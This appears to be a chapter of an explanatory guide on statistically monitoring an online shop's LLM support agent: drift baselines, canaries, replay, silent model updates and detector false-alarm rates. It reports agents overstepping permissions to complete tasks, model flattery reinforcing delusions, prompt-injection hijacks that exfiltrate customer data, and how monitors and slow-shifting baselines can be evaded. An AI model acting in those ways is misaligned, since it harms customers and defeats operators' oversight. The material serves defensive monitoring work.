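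*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as this kind of problem, in which a higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. The usual tables for choosing the limit assume that each day's figure is independent of the last. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed for one false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38 when neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5. A bad batch of kettles could easily cause this, because the complaints arrive over several days. The standard remedy is to predict each day's figure from the previous days and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

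### Websites the agent has not visited before

The harness keeps a first-seen list to detect new domains. Each row records a domain and the date, session, model version and prompt hash of the agent's first visit. When the agent requests a page from a domain that is not on the list, the harness adds a row and marks the session.

The harness should group subdomains, or the list will fill up with duplicates. A courier might use `north.courier.example` and `south.courier.example` for different depots, and both belong under `courier.example`. Programmers usually group names using the Public Suffix List, a shared list of the endings under which people can register names. Keeping only the last two parts of every name would put every British company with a `.co.uk` address under `co.uk`.

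Grouping can also hide a threat. Some hosting services let anyone open a site under a shared domain, such as `github.io`. If the shop grouped all of these sites together, an attacker's page would count as known once the agent had visited any other page there. The Public Suffix List separates the sites on many of these services, but it doesn't cover every service.

Most new domains are harmless. On the first day every domain is new, and even after a month the agent might find 30 a day as customers ask about unfamiliar brands. At two minutes each, checking them would take an hour of staff time every day. A reputation service can shorten the list by reporting how recently someone registered a domain and whether security companies have linked it to attacks. Amazon sells a related service, GuardDuty, which it says searches network traffic and domain-lookup logs for warning signs such as known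 malicious addresses. These logs can also include requests that bypass the harness.

A domain's good reputation doesn't make a visit safe, since an attacker can collect stolen data through a reputable text-sharing site. The shop could let the agent read pages on new domains with good reputations but require staff approval before the agent submits a form or opens an unusually long URL. Customers would then wait for staff only in those cases.

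Before comparing two prompts by their new domains, the shop should freeze a copy of the list of domains already seen and check the domains visited under each prompt against it. If both prompts share a list that keeps growing, the agent will usually reach a new site first under the prompt with more traffic, and the site will no longer count as new when the agent reaches it under the other prompt.

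With a frozen list of known domains, 40 of 10,000 baseline sessions might contact a domain that isn't on the list, compared with 15 of 1,500 sessions on the new prompt. The two-proportion test gives a *z* of about 3.1 and a *p*-value of about 0.0017, which is below even the limit for 20 metrics. But all 15 sessions may have opened the same new kettle brand's website. Staff should read the 15 domain names, which takes a minute, before they react to the test result.

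### What a change in refusals can mean

The shop can turn many of its written rules, such as "no refund after 30 days" or "email only the address on the order", into automatic checks. Some checks run in the harness and block any call that breaks a rule. Others run later on the logs and find violations after they happen. The shop should count attempted and completed violations separately, because a blocked refund costs it nothing.

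The number of refusals is hard to interpret alone. In the following cases, each with 10,000 sessions, the harness starts from 50 refused refunds a day:

| Case | Refund requests in the log | Refused | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Stricter rule | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Worse agent | 350 | 150 | 200 |
| Attack | 350, with 100 from ten sessions | 150 | 200 |
| Broken logger | 200 | 0 | 200 |

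Refusals triple under the stricter rule, although the agent requests as many refunds as before. The shop can confirm that the rule caused the increase by applying it to the baseline's stored calls. If the rule would have refused 150 of those calls too, the agent has not changed.

When the agent gets worse, it makes more requests, and the harness refuses the extra ones under the old rule. An attack may produce the same totals, but a few sessions account for most of the increase, perhaps because a customer keeps pressing for money or a web page contains planted instructions. If each baseline refusal comes from a different session, the attack raises the number of sessions with a refusal from 50 to only 60. The shop therefore needs to count both sessions and calls, although the tests above use only sessions.

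In the last case, the harness is still refusing requests but has stopped logging the refusals, so they seem to have stopped. The nightly comparison with the payment company's list would not reveal this, because a refused refund never reaches the payment company. Sharif (2026) proposes numbering each agent's events so that missing records leave a gap, in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*. This is an individual's draft that expired in October 2026, not an internet standard. The numbering works only if the software assigns a number before the record goes missing. Every morning, the shop can also send a test request that the harness has to refuse, then check that the refusal appears in the log.

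A rise in violations may mean that the agent is exceeding its permissions to get its task done, rather than that it has become confused. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the first time agents exceeded their permissions in test cases. A panel of three language models judged that 85.4% of these first violations helped with the task and showed no sign of a competing error. In the shop, an agent might look up another customer's order to help find a lost parcel.

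The evidence is weak, though. The judges agreed 92.4% of the time, but nearly all their answers fell into one category, so chance alone would produce high agreement. A statistic that corrects for chance was only 0.045, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test also includes only cases where agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, so it does not show how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

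### When no violations have occurred

Serious violations may be so rare that a new prompt produces none in its first 1,500 sessions. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three:

$$p_{\text{max}} \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{1{,}500} = 0.2\%$$

The shop can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.2%. At 10,000 sessions a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 20 violations a day. To rule out more than one a day, the shop would need about 30,000 sessions without a violation. The calculation covers only violations that the shop's checks can recognise.

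The two-proportion test is unreliable when counts are very small. If the baseline has three violations in 10,000 sessions and the new prompt has two in 1,500, the test gives a *p*-value of 0.07. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives 0.13. Neither is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but if the two violations involved sending customer data to a stranger, staff should read those sessions without waiting for more data.

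### Fixed and moving baselines

All these comparisons depend on what the operator counts as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between fixed limits, which are calculated once from an initial period, and adaptive limits, which are recalculated from a window of recent observations. Fixed limits suit a stable system, while adaptive limits allow for natural drift.

A fixed baseline from March would cause false alarms in December, when the shop has new products and many first-time buyers. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually mark every day as abnormal. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data and then using a rolling baseline, with a weekly window for agents that developers are still changing and a monthly or longer one for stable agents.

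A weekly window can miss a slow rise. If refunds rise by one a day, from 200 to 300 over 100 days, each day's count is only about four above the average of the previous week. That is far less than one standard deviation, so the alarm may never go off, even though the shop ends up paying 50% more refunds. Against a fixed baseline of 200, the rise would pass three standard deviations in about six weeks.

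Sharif proposes keeping both a 24-hour and a 90-day baseline, partly because an attacker could shift the short one a little at a time. A large difference between the two would raise an alarm. The 90-day baseline would catch daily refunds rising by one each day, because its average lags by about 45 days. If refunds rose half as fast, the daily count would stay only about 23 above the average, or 1.6 standard deviations, and the rise could go unnoticed. The shop should therefore also keep one fixed baseline and replace it only after a person has reviewed and accepted the new behaviour.

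A baseline should exclude days with known faults. One day with 60,000 emails in a four-week baseline would raise the daily average from 6,000 to about 7,900 and make the next fault harder to detect.

A drift monitor needs a new baseline when the agent's model changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used CUSUM to monitor individual runs step by step. A monitor calibrated on the small open model Qwen 2.5 raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when it was moved to another small model, Llama 3.1. It also distinguished good runs from bad ones barely better than chance. After recalibration on Llama, it scored 0.885 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results come from one preprint by one author, and a monitor of single runs may be more sensitive to a change of model than a daily refund rate is.

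If the shop's staff edit the prompt every Monday, the shop won't have AWS's two to four weeks of data on any version. It can instead compare each new version with the last one that staff accepted. If it compared only with the previous week's version, ten small edits could each pass the test and together double the refund rate.

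## How can a change be traced to the model, the prompt or the users?

Suppose the shop switches its agent to a new model on a Monday, and over the next week the refund rate rises from 2.0% to 3.5% of sessions. At 10,000 sessions a day, random variation between sessions is very unlikely to explain this. The new model handled every session that week, so finding its name on every extra refund in the log is little evidence that it caused the rise. To find the cause, the shop has to estimate what the refund rate would have been without the new model.

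### When the customers change and the agent doesn't

The agent normally issues a refund in 8% of sessions about returns and in 0.5% of all other sessions. If the new model arrives just after a big sale, the share of sessions about returns might double:

| | Sessions about returns | Refunds from returns | Refunds from other sessions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week before | 20% | 0.20 × 8% = 1.6% | 0.80 × 0.5% = 0.4% | 2.0% |
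| Week after | 40% | 0.40 × 8% = 3.2% | 0.60 × 0.5% = 0.3% | 3.5% |

The agent treats each kind of customer exactly as before, and the whole rise comes from the mix of questions. Statisticians call this confounding, because something else that affects refunds changed at the same time as the model. The shop can correct for it by applying the new refund rates to the old mix:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_c w_c^{\text{old}} \, r_c^{\text{new}} = 0.20 \times 8\% + 0.80 \times 0.5\% = 2.0\%$$

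Here *w* is each topic's share of sessions and *r* is its refund rate.

Testing each topic separately also helps the shop find real changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) introduced a mild drop in quality on one topic in a stream of scored answers. A test of the overall average never detected the drop, but separate tests for each topic did.

The shop should assign topics with a fixed rule based on the customer's first message. If the agent labels its own sessions, a new model may label more of them as returns, which could hide a real change. The correction covers only the differences the shop measures. For example, if more of the returned kettles are cracked than before, the refund rate within returns will rise even if the agent hasn't changed.

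### Splitting customers at random

A canary avoids much of this problem. The operator first sends a small share of traffic to the new version while the old version handles the rest. If the operator assigns customers to the versions at random, both groups will have about the same share of cracked kettles and angry customers, and will also be similar in ways that nobody measured.

The harness can split customers by hashing each account number and giving the new model to the 5% with the lowest hashes. It should split by customer rather than by session, because someone who is refused a refund may start another chat and reach the other version. The analysis then has to treat all of a customer's sessions as one unit.

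The two groups must also run at the same time. If the shop compares this week's canary with last week's traffic, a difference could come from the users instead of the new version. The same is true if the canary contains only staff or only night-time sessions. Before the real test, the shop can run both groups on the old version for a few days. If their refund rates differ by more than chance would explain, the split or the log is faulty.

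A canary tests changes that the shop makes. If the provider alters a model without notice, the shop has no old version to give the other customers.

### When two changes matter only together

Engineers usually advise changing one thing at a time. The shop might still get the wrong answer that way if the new model and a new prompt affect each other. Suppose the four possible combinations give these refund rates:

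| | Old prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| New model | 2.1% | 3.4% |

If the shop changes the model and then the prompt, refunds jump at the prompt change, so staff blame the prompt. If it changes the prompt before the model, they blame the model. In fact, neither change does much alone. The part of the rise that appears only when they are combined, which statisticians call the interaction, is

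$$3.4 - 2.1 - 2.0 + 2.0 = 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

To measure the interaction, the shop has to run all four combinations of old and new model and prompt at once, with customers assigned at random. It needs about 4,300 sessions per combination for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size. With traffic split evenly, the test takes a little under two days and costs the shop about 60 extra refunds. Comparing only the old pair with the new pair would take about 2,100 sessions each, but it would not separate the model's effect from the prompt's.

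Real models can show far larger interactions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their tasks was to count the "happy numbers" in a range, which takes several steps of simple arithmetic. They tried it with and without an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions was:

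| | Answer directly | Reason step by step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The June version mostly ignored the instruction to reason. A developer who asked for direct answers would have measured a 5-point gain, while one who asked for reasoning would have measured a 48-point drop. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is a good reason to test a new model with the prompt that will be used in deployment.

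### Replaying the same requests

Replay prevents differences between customers from affecting the comparison. The shop stores 1,000 past requests about returns, along with the order records and other tool results that the agent saw. It then sends them to both versions in a test copy of the harness, where the refund tool issues no real refunds.

Conversations are harder to replay than single requests. The new version may look up a record that the old one never opened, so the test copy needs a database to query. A customer's second message may also answer a question that appeared only in the old version's reply. The shop can limit the comparison to the agent's first decision or use another model to simulate the customer, which adds its own variation.

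The share of requests whose outcome changes (*D* in the *RADE* formula) depends on which requests the shop stores. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, the June version called almost every number composite. It scored 51% because half of the test numbers were prime, but it would have scored about 2% on primes alone and nearly 100% on composites alone. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests, which makes results comparable over time, and on a fresh set, which reflects what users now ask.

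*D* also combines changes in opposite directions. Suppose the old version refunds 80 of the 1,000 requests and the new one refunds 96. If 30 requests gained a refund and 14 lost one, *D* is 4.4%, although the refund rate rose by only 1.6 points. The shop can test whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would allow:

$$z = \frac{30 - 14}{\sqrt{30 + 14}} \approx 2.4$$

This is McNemar's test, and it gives a *p*-value of about 0.016. If the same totals had come from two different sets of 1,000 customers, *z* would be only about 1.3. Using the same requests on both sides removes much of the noise.

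Replay can also narrow down a cause after the new prompt has gone live, provided that the shop keeps a small random group of customers on the old prompt:

| Cause | Refund rate at the old mix of topics | Customers kept on the old prompt | Replay with the old prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More questions about returns | No change | Refunds rise | No change |
| The shop's edit to the prompt | Rises | No change | No change |
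| The provider's change to the model | Rises | Refunds rise | Outcomes change |
| Different data from an outside tool | Rises | Refunds rise | No change |

The replay uses stored tool results, so new data from a tool does not affect it. The table covers only changes with a single cause. If the provider's change affects only the new prompt, the results will look the same as those of a prompt edit. Staff will then also have to replay the requests with the new prompt, which works only if they saved earlier results for that prompt.

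### How often does one version disagree with itself?

Some outcomes would change even if the shop replayed the requests twice on the same version, because models usually choose each word partly at random. Turning that randomness off does not make them fully repeatable, because a provider processes many customers' requests together and on different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the probabilities behind its reply kept fluctuating.

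Before interpreting *D*, the shop should run each version twice and measure how often its answers differ between runs. Chen and colleagues measured rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for GPT-3.5's answers to a survey of opinion questions. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers differed, so randomness explains only a small part of the change.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the agent issues a refund, the relation is exact:

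$$D = \frac{S_{\text{old}} + S_{\text{new}}}{2} + \text{average of } (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})^2$$

*S* is each version's disagreement with itself, and *p* is the chance that it refunds a given request. Because the last term is squared, small shifts spread over many requests barely affect it. If the chance of a refund rose by 5 points on every request, the last term would be only 0.25 points, although the agent would issue 50 more refunds per 1,000 requests. The shop should therefore always check the gains and losses as well as *D*.

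Kaplan's null test made 40 comparisons between two rounds of answers from the same model, measuring how often it declined to seek extra power or resources for itself. The two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Two of the 40 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, which is the number expected by chance.

The test used 30 questions, each in six wordings. With reasoning on, it could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or on a model without a reasoning phase, the drift had to be 6.5 to 11 points. More questions would make smaller drifts detectable, but a better scoring model would help much less, since most of the noise came from the models under test. Kaplan also found differences of up to 3 points when the same model ran on different servers. An operator can't choose the provider's servers, but it can alternate requests between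 the two versions so that periods of poor server performance don't all fall on one version.

### When the judge changes

Some of the shop's figures may come from another model, such as a judge model that scores every email on whether it promises something the shop doesn't offer. If the provider updates the judge, the scores can fall even though the agent's emails haven't changed.

Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have scored once. The current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals. The agent can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge has changed.

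To decide when the gap has really moved, Li uses a running bet. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets a little on each new score:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[1 + \lambda_i (q_0 - g_i)\right]$$

*W* is the gambler's money, *g* is the latest gap on a scale from 0 to 1, *q*₀ is the average gap at the start, and *λ* is the size of the bet, fixed before the score arrives. While the judge stays the same, the bets are fair, and the chance that £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20. A second gambler bets on a move in the other direction, so the shop would set the alarm at £40 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

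The shop can check the bet after every score without adding false alarms. It couldn't do this with a standard test, which raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed when Li reran it after each new score.

Li tested the method by replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge. The method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs, in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. But if the agent and the judge both appear to drift at about the same time, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so a real fault in the agent could go unnoticed until someone scores its recent work by hand.

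### Do models change behind the same name?

The best-known evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti and colleagues describe this as happening without a version change, but Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI offered the versions as separate snapshots. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A test harness that removed the marks would have shown an improvement, with 70% of the June version's programs passing the tests, compared with 52% in March.

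Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts. The models handled database and login code consistently but varied on structured data. One wrapped its output in extra fields, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Most of these differences were between models with different names, so they are a reason to test an upgrade before adopting it. The database function that failed on its second day could have been just as unreliable on its first, since code that fails a fifth of the time still passes five runs in a row about a third of the time.

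*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by documenting a reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour under a single model name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. Another model played a trusting user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, many of them about conspiracies or delusions, and a fixed version of GPT-5 graded the replies. In mid-August 2025, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By early October, the balance had reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, which makes a change in the test itself a less likely explanation.

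According to OpenAI's documentation, this name pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was using, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI pointed it to a different version. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as on the ChatGPT website. They assumed that the underlying model was the same in both. If so, the software around the model caused the difference, and the shop should replay requests through its own harness instead of sending them straight to the model.

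To look for changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent a very short prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which developers send requests) at 10 providers. They requested a single token of output, roughly a word or part of one, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely choices. A lasting shift in those probabilities meant that something had changed. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints.

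At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities this check needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts on which two replies are almost equally likely, since even a tiny change to the model can alter which one is more likely.

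Neither method shows what changed or whether it matters. The cause may be the model, the provider's system prompt or a new type of chip, and the agent may still issue the same refunds. The shop should run its replay when either method raises an alarm.

### Did OpenAI silently change a dated model?

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, argues that `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` changed, although a dated snapshot should not change at all. Liu used the model as a judge. A second model answered tasks using one of 11 strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one written using a standard strategy. A program then used the winning strategies more often. Liu measured "coupling", or how far practice on text tasks altered the strategies the program later settled on for visual tasks. Zero means no effect,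 and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

| Runs | Service that passed on the requests | Number of runs | Average coupling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | api2d | 8 | 1.18 |
| June 2026 | api2d | 8 | 0.00 |
| 27 June 2026 | DMXAPI | 5 | 1.25 |

Liu writes that "the only plausible explanation" for the fall to zero "is a silent model update." The statistical test provides very strong evidence that the May and June results differ (*p* < 0.0001), but it does not identify the cause.

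The rest of the evidence fits a fault between the user and the model at least as well as a silent update to the model. The requests in May and June went through api2d, an intermediary, which could have passed them to another model or returned errors. When Liu used a different service on 27 June, the same dated model produced strong coupling again. A silent update would have had to be made and reversed within weeks, or affect only one of the two routes.

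The exact zeros are also suspicious, because a judge with new preferences would probably still cause some variation across eight runs. If its verdicts had been missing or unreadable and the program had skipped them, the strategies would never have changed and the coupling would have been exactly zero. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy was exactly zero, and Liu excluded that result as a data error.

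Liu's account of the checks is inconsistent too. One passage says a replication through OpenAI's official interface was completed using DMXAPI, while another says nobody attempted one. The checks therefore don't support the inference of a silent update. A much better test would have been to send the same requests directly to OpenAI on the same day and keep the raw replies.

### When can the shop go back?

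Finding the cause helps only if the shop can do something about it. Whether it can restore the old behaviour depends on who controls the part that changed:

| What changed | Can the shop restore it? |
| --- | --- |
| Its own prompt or tool descriptions | Yes, from the text stored under the old hash |
| The model it requested | Only while the provider still serves the old one |
| The model behind a pointer | Only if the provider offers the earlier version under a fixed name |
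| The provider's servers or system prompt | No, only the provider can |
| An outside tool | Only if its owner keeps the old version running |
| The customers | No |

In the shop's two-by-two example, going back to either the old model or the old prompt would bring refunds down to about 2%. If the provider is about to retire the old model, the shop can keep the new one and restore the old prompt. But in the happy-number test, neither prompt got the June version of GPT-4 above 36%, so only going back to the March version could have restored the earlier accuracy.

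Providers sometimes reverse a change to their models. In April 2025, as Kirgis and colleagues recount, users complained that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them excessively, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. In August, after complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Only OpenAI could reverse these changes, so a business that depended on the old behaviour had to wait.

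A changed tool can rule out a rollback even when the old model and prompt are still available. Suppose the payment company replaces its refund service with one that takes amounts in pence instead of pounds. If the shop restores last month's prompt and tool descriptions, the agent may request 40 for a £40 refund, and the customer will receive 40p. The shop has to adapt the old version to the new tool and test it again, as it would a new release.

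The shop should also prepare for the old model's retirement while that model still works. It can run its stored requests through the model several times and save every outcome and tool call. After the model has gone, those results are the only old behaviour left to compare with, and the repeated runs help the shop tell a real change from the old model's own randomness. The saved results can also confirm that a rollback has worked. If the restored version's results differ from them more often than the old model's runs differed from each other, something else has changed.

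## How much harmful behaviour does this monitoring miss?

Suppose one of the shop's 10,000 daily sessions is harmful, perhaps because instructions on a web page have led the agent to send a customer's address to a stranger. The shop runs a detector that catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day it raises about 101 alarms, and about 100 of them are false. The share of alarms that are true is

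$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

Here *π* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful sessions that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend more than eight hours a day looking for one harmful session. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

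Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. Published tests can encourage this mistake by including a much higher share of harmful cases than the shop would see. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for rogue agents, 8.1% of the runs were rogue. The best detector, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, so 60% of its alarms were true. A detector that looked for fixed patterns caught 86% but flagged 78% of the harmless runs, so only 8.9% of its alarms were true. At the shop's rate of one harmful case in 10,000, even the judge would raise about 560 false alarms a day.

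*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before an agent carries them out. Its standard is lenient: a model may miss up to 25% of the unethical cases, and at least 70% of its alarms must be correct. No model met both conditions when 8% of cases were unethical. The 8% is the share of user requests that are malicious, used as a stand-in because nobody has a good figure for how often models misbehave.

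### Adding a second signal

The shop could add a second detector with the same accuracy and show staff only the sessions that both detectors flag. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

| Sessions that staff see | Harmful sessions caught per day | Harmless sessions flagged per day | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by one detector | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
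| Flagged by both, with independent mistakes | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| Flagged by both, when the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 0.90 | 30 | 2.9% |

If the mistakes are independent, staff get about two alarms a day, and nearly half are true. But the shop misses a harmful session about every ten days instead of every twenty.

Two language models that read the same log are unlikely to make their mistakes independently. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki gave the same monitoring instructions to Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models' verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.69 out of 1, whereas their error rates imply a score of about 0.4 if their mistakes were independent.

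A different kind of evidence makes a better second signal. In the shop's baseline, 40 of 10,000 sessions contacted a new domain. If sessions that triggered false alarms were no more likely than others to contact a new domain, requiring both signals would leave one false alarm every two or three days. But the shop would miss any harm that didn't involve a new domain, so it can't require both signals for every kind of alarm.

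### Detectors for hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 published evaluations of detectors for agents that had been hijacked (had followed a prompt injection) or were otherwise abnormal. Where test sets mixed good and bad runs, the share of bad runs ranged from 16% to 86% across test sets, but nobody varied the share within an evaluation.

They then ran their own tests on two public collections of agent sessions. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in areas such as email and banking. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real models, from which they used 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift and set each alarm threshold on the training data, without adjusting it for the test. They also tried AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set.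 It needed no training on either collection.

The table gives the results on AgentDrift, followed by each detector's ranking score (AUROC) on AgentDojo. This score is the chance that a detector rates a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector reads | Hijacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | True alarms if 2% of sessions are hijacked | AUROC, AgentDrift | AUROC, AgentDojo |
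| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of results | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.830 | 0.482 |
| Behaviour and the number of calls to each tool | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.879 | 0.473 |
| Behaviour and the order of the tool calls | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.936 | 0.513 |
| The full text of every step | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% | 0.999 | 0.520 |
| Tool names and arguments (AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3) | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.856 | 0.930 |

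The second detector uses tool counts, so it is the closest to the shop's own monitoring. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, it raises about 12 false alarms for every true one when 2% of sessions are hijacked. If one in 10,000 sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 1,900 false alarms a day.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. This detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions built to resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, between 3.9% and 11.7% of its alarms would be true, depending on the mix. A detector that works well in a quiet week could therefore do much worse during a sale, when many honest customers ask for unusual things.

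New tools also made the detectors less reliable. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from the detectors during the test. Once about half of the calls used unfamiliar names, the detector that counts tools no longer did better than the one that reads only behaviour. When all the names were unfamiliar, the score of the detector that reads the order of calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and it flagged 74% of harmless sessions. Its training had included no unknown tools, so its response to them was arbitrary.

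Hiding some names during training mostly fixed the false alarms, keeping the rate between 5% and 7%. If one of the shop's suppliers renamed all its tools, the monitor could raise many alarms even though the agent was doing the same work as before.

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The same kinds of detector could learn the task when trained on other AgentDojo sessions, scoring between 0.741 and 0.996. The detectors trained on AgentDrift had probably learned quirks of its data. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of its ordinary training sessions and under 5% of the hijacked ones. Many other words also distinguished the two kinds of session, so removing the digits barely changed the text detector's score.

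AlignmentCheck still performed well on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 when run on Llama and 0.934 on Claude. However, Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate AlignmentCheck's instructions, which may have inflated these scores. Its alarms were also unreliable. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 32% of the Claude version's alarms would be correct on AgentDojo and only 5.4% on AgentDrift.

These tests scored sessions after they had finished, so a "caught" hijack could already have done its damage. They also left out attackers who adapt to the detector. The shop should measure any detector on its own traffic before relying on it. When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate is almost the same as the share of all sessions flagged, so it is easy to estimate. To estimate how much harm the detector catches, the shop has to stage harmful sessions in a test copy, and the result will apply only to the kinds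 of harm it staged.

### A detector that reads the user's prompt

A product can be called "drift detection" without examining the agent's behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (Chunxiao Wang, 2026) describes a detector for coding agents such as Claude Code. The detector compares each user prompt with 25 sentences describing good working habits and 35 describing known mistakes, such as writing a password into the code.

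An embedding model turns the prompt and the sentences into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. The detector averages the prompt's similarity to the three closest sentences in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\text{score} = \bar{s}_{\text{good}} - \bar{s}_{\text{bad}}$$

The monitor raises an alert if the score falls below −0.032, or if the prompt is very similar to any of the bad sentences. The alert is added to the model's context before the model answers.

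Wang tested the detector on 100 invented prompts, half of them labelled as deviations. The first version used slogans such as "simplicity over cleverness" and scored an AUROC of 0.51, no better than guessing. Rewriting the slogans as first-person descriptions of a task raised the score to 0.79, because users' prompts look more like tasks than slogans. Switching to a multilingual embedding model raised it to 0.84. Wang then added ten sentences based on test prompts that the detector had got wrong, and the score on the same test set rose to 0.92.

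Wang acknowledges that this last figure is weak evidence about new prompts. The paper's summary gives a lower figure, 0.83, for separate prompts from real sessions, but the paper doesn't include the results behind it. They are listed as still "to follow" in the section on that test.

The detector reads only the request, not the agent's actions, so even a perfect score would not show that it can recognise a misbehaving agent. If a customer politely asks about a cracked kettle and the agent wrongly refunds £400, nothing in the request indicates a problem. The detector may also flag an improper request that the agent correctly refuses.

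Wang also tested whether the alerts improved the answers of six models, using 20 prompts for each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.83 to 0.84, a difference chance could easily explain. One of the four measures, resistance to false claims about earlier agreements, rose from 0.80 to 0.87 (*p* ≈ 0.03). This improvement would not pass a Bonferroni correction for four measures, so it needs a larger test.

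### The case for monitoring the whole system

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should expect attacks and failures as part of normal operation. An application built on a language model can fail while each component appears to work, and whether its output is wrong may depend on the context. These failures can be harder to detect than faults in ordinary software, which usually have visible symptoms and known diagnostic signs. Better models, testing and filters reduce them but can't rule them out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators need records from every stage, including the user's message, the documents the agent retrieves, its tool calls and the final reply.

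One of their examples is a legal agent that looks up past court decisions in a search index, a stored copy of documents organised for searching. A faulty data process refreshes the index with outdated decisions, and the agent starts to cite law that no longer applies. Nobody notices, because nobody has recorded the index's version or the date of its contents. The model, the prompt, the search tool and how often the agent calls it could all be unchanged.

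The shop would have this problem if its agent looked up the returns policy in an index and someone accidentally reloaded last year's pages. The agent would go back to the old 60-day period, and neither hash would change. To trace the mistake, the shop would need to log the index version and the date of each page alongside the tool call. It could also ask the agent a few fixed questions after every refresh, such as how long a customer has to return a kettle.

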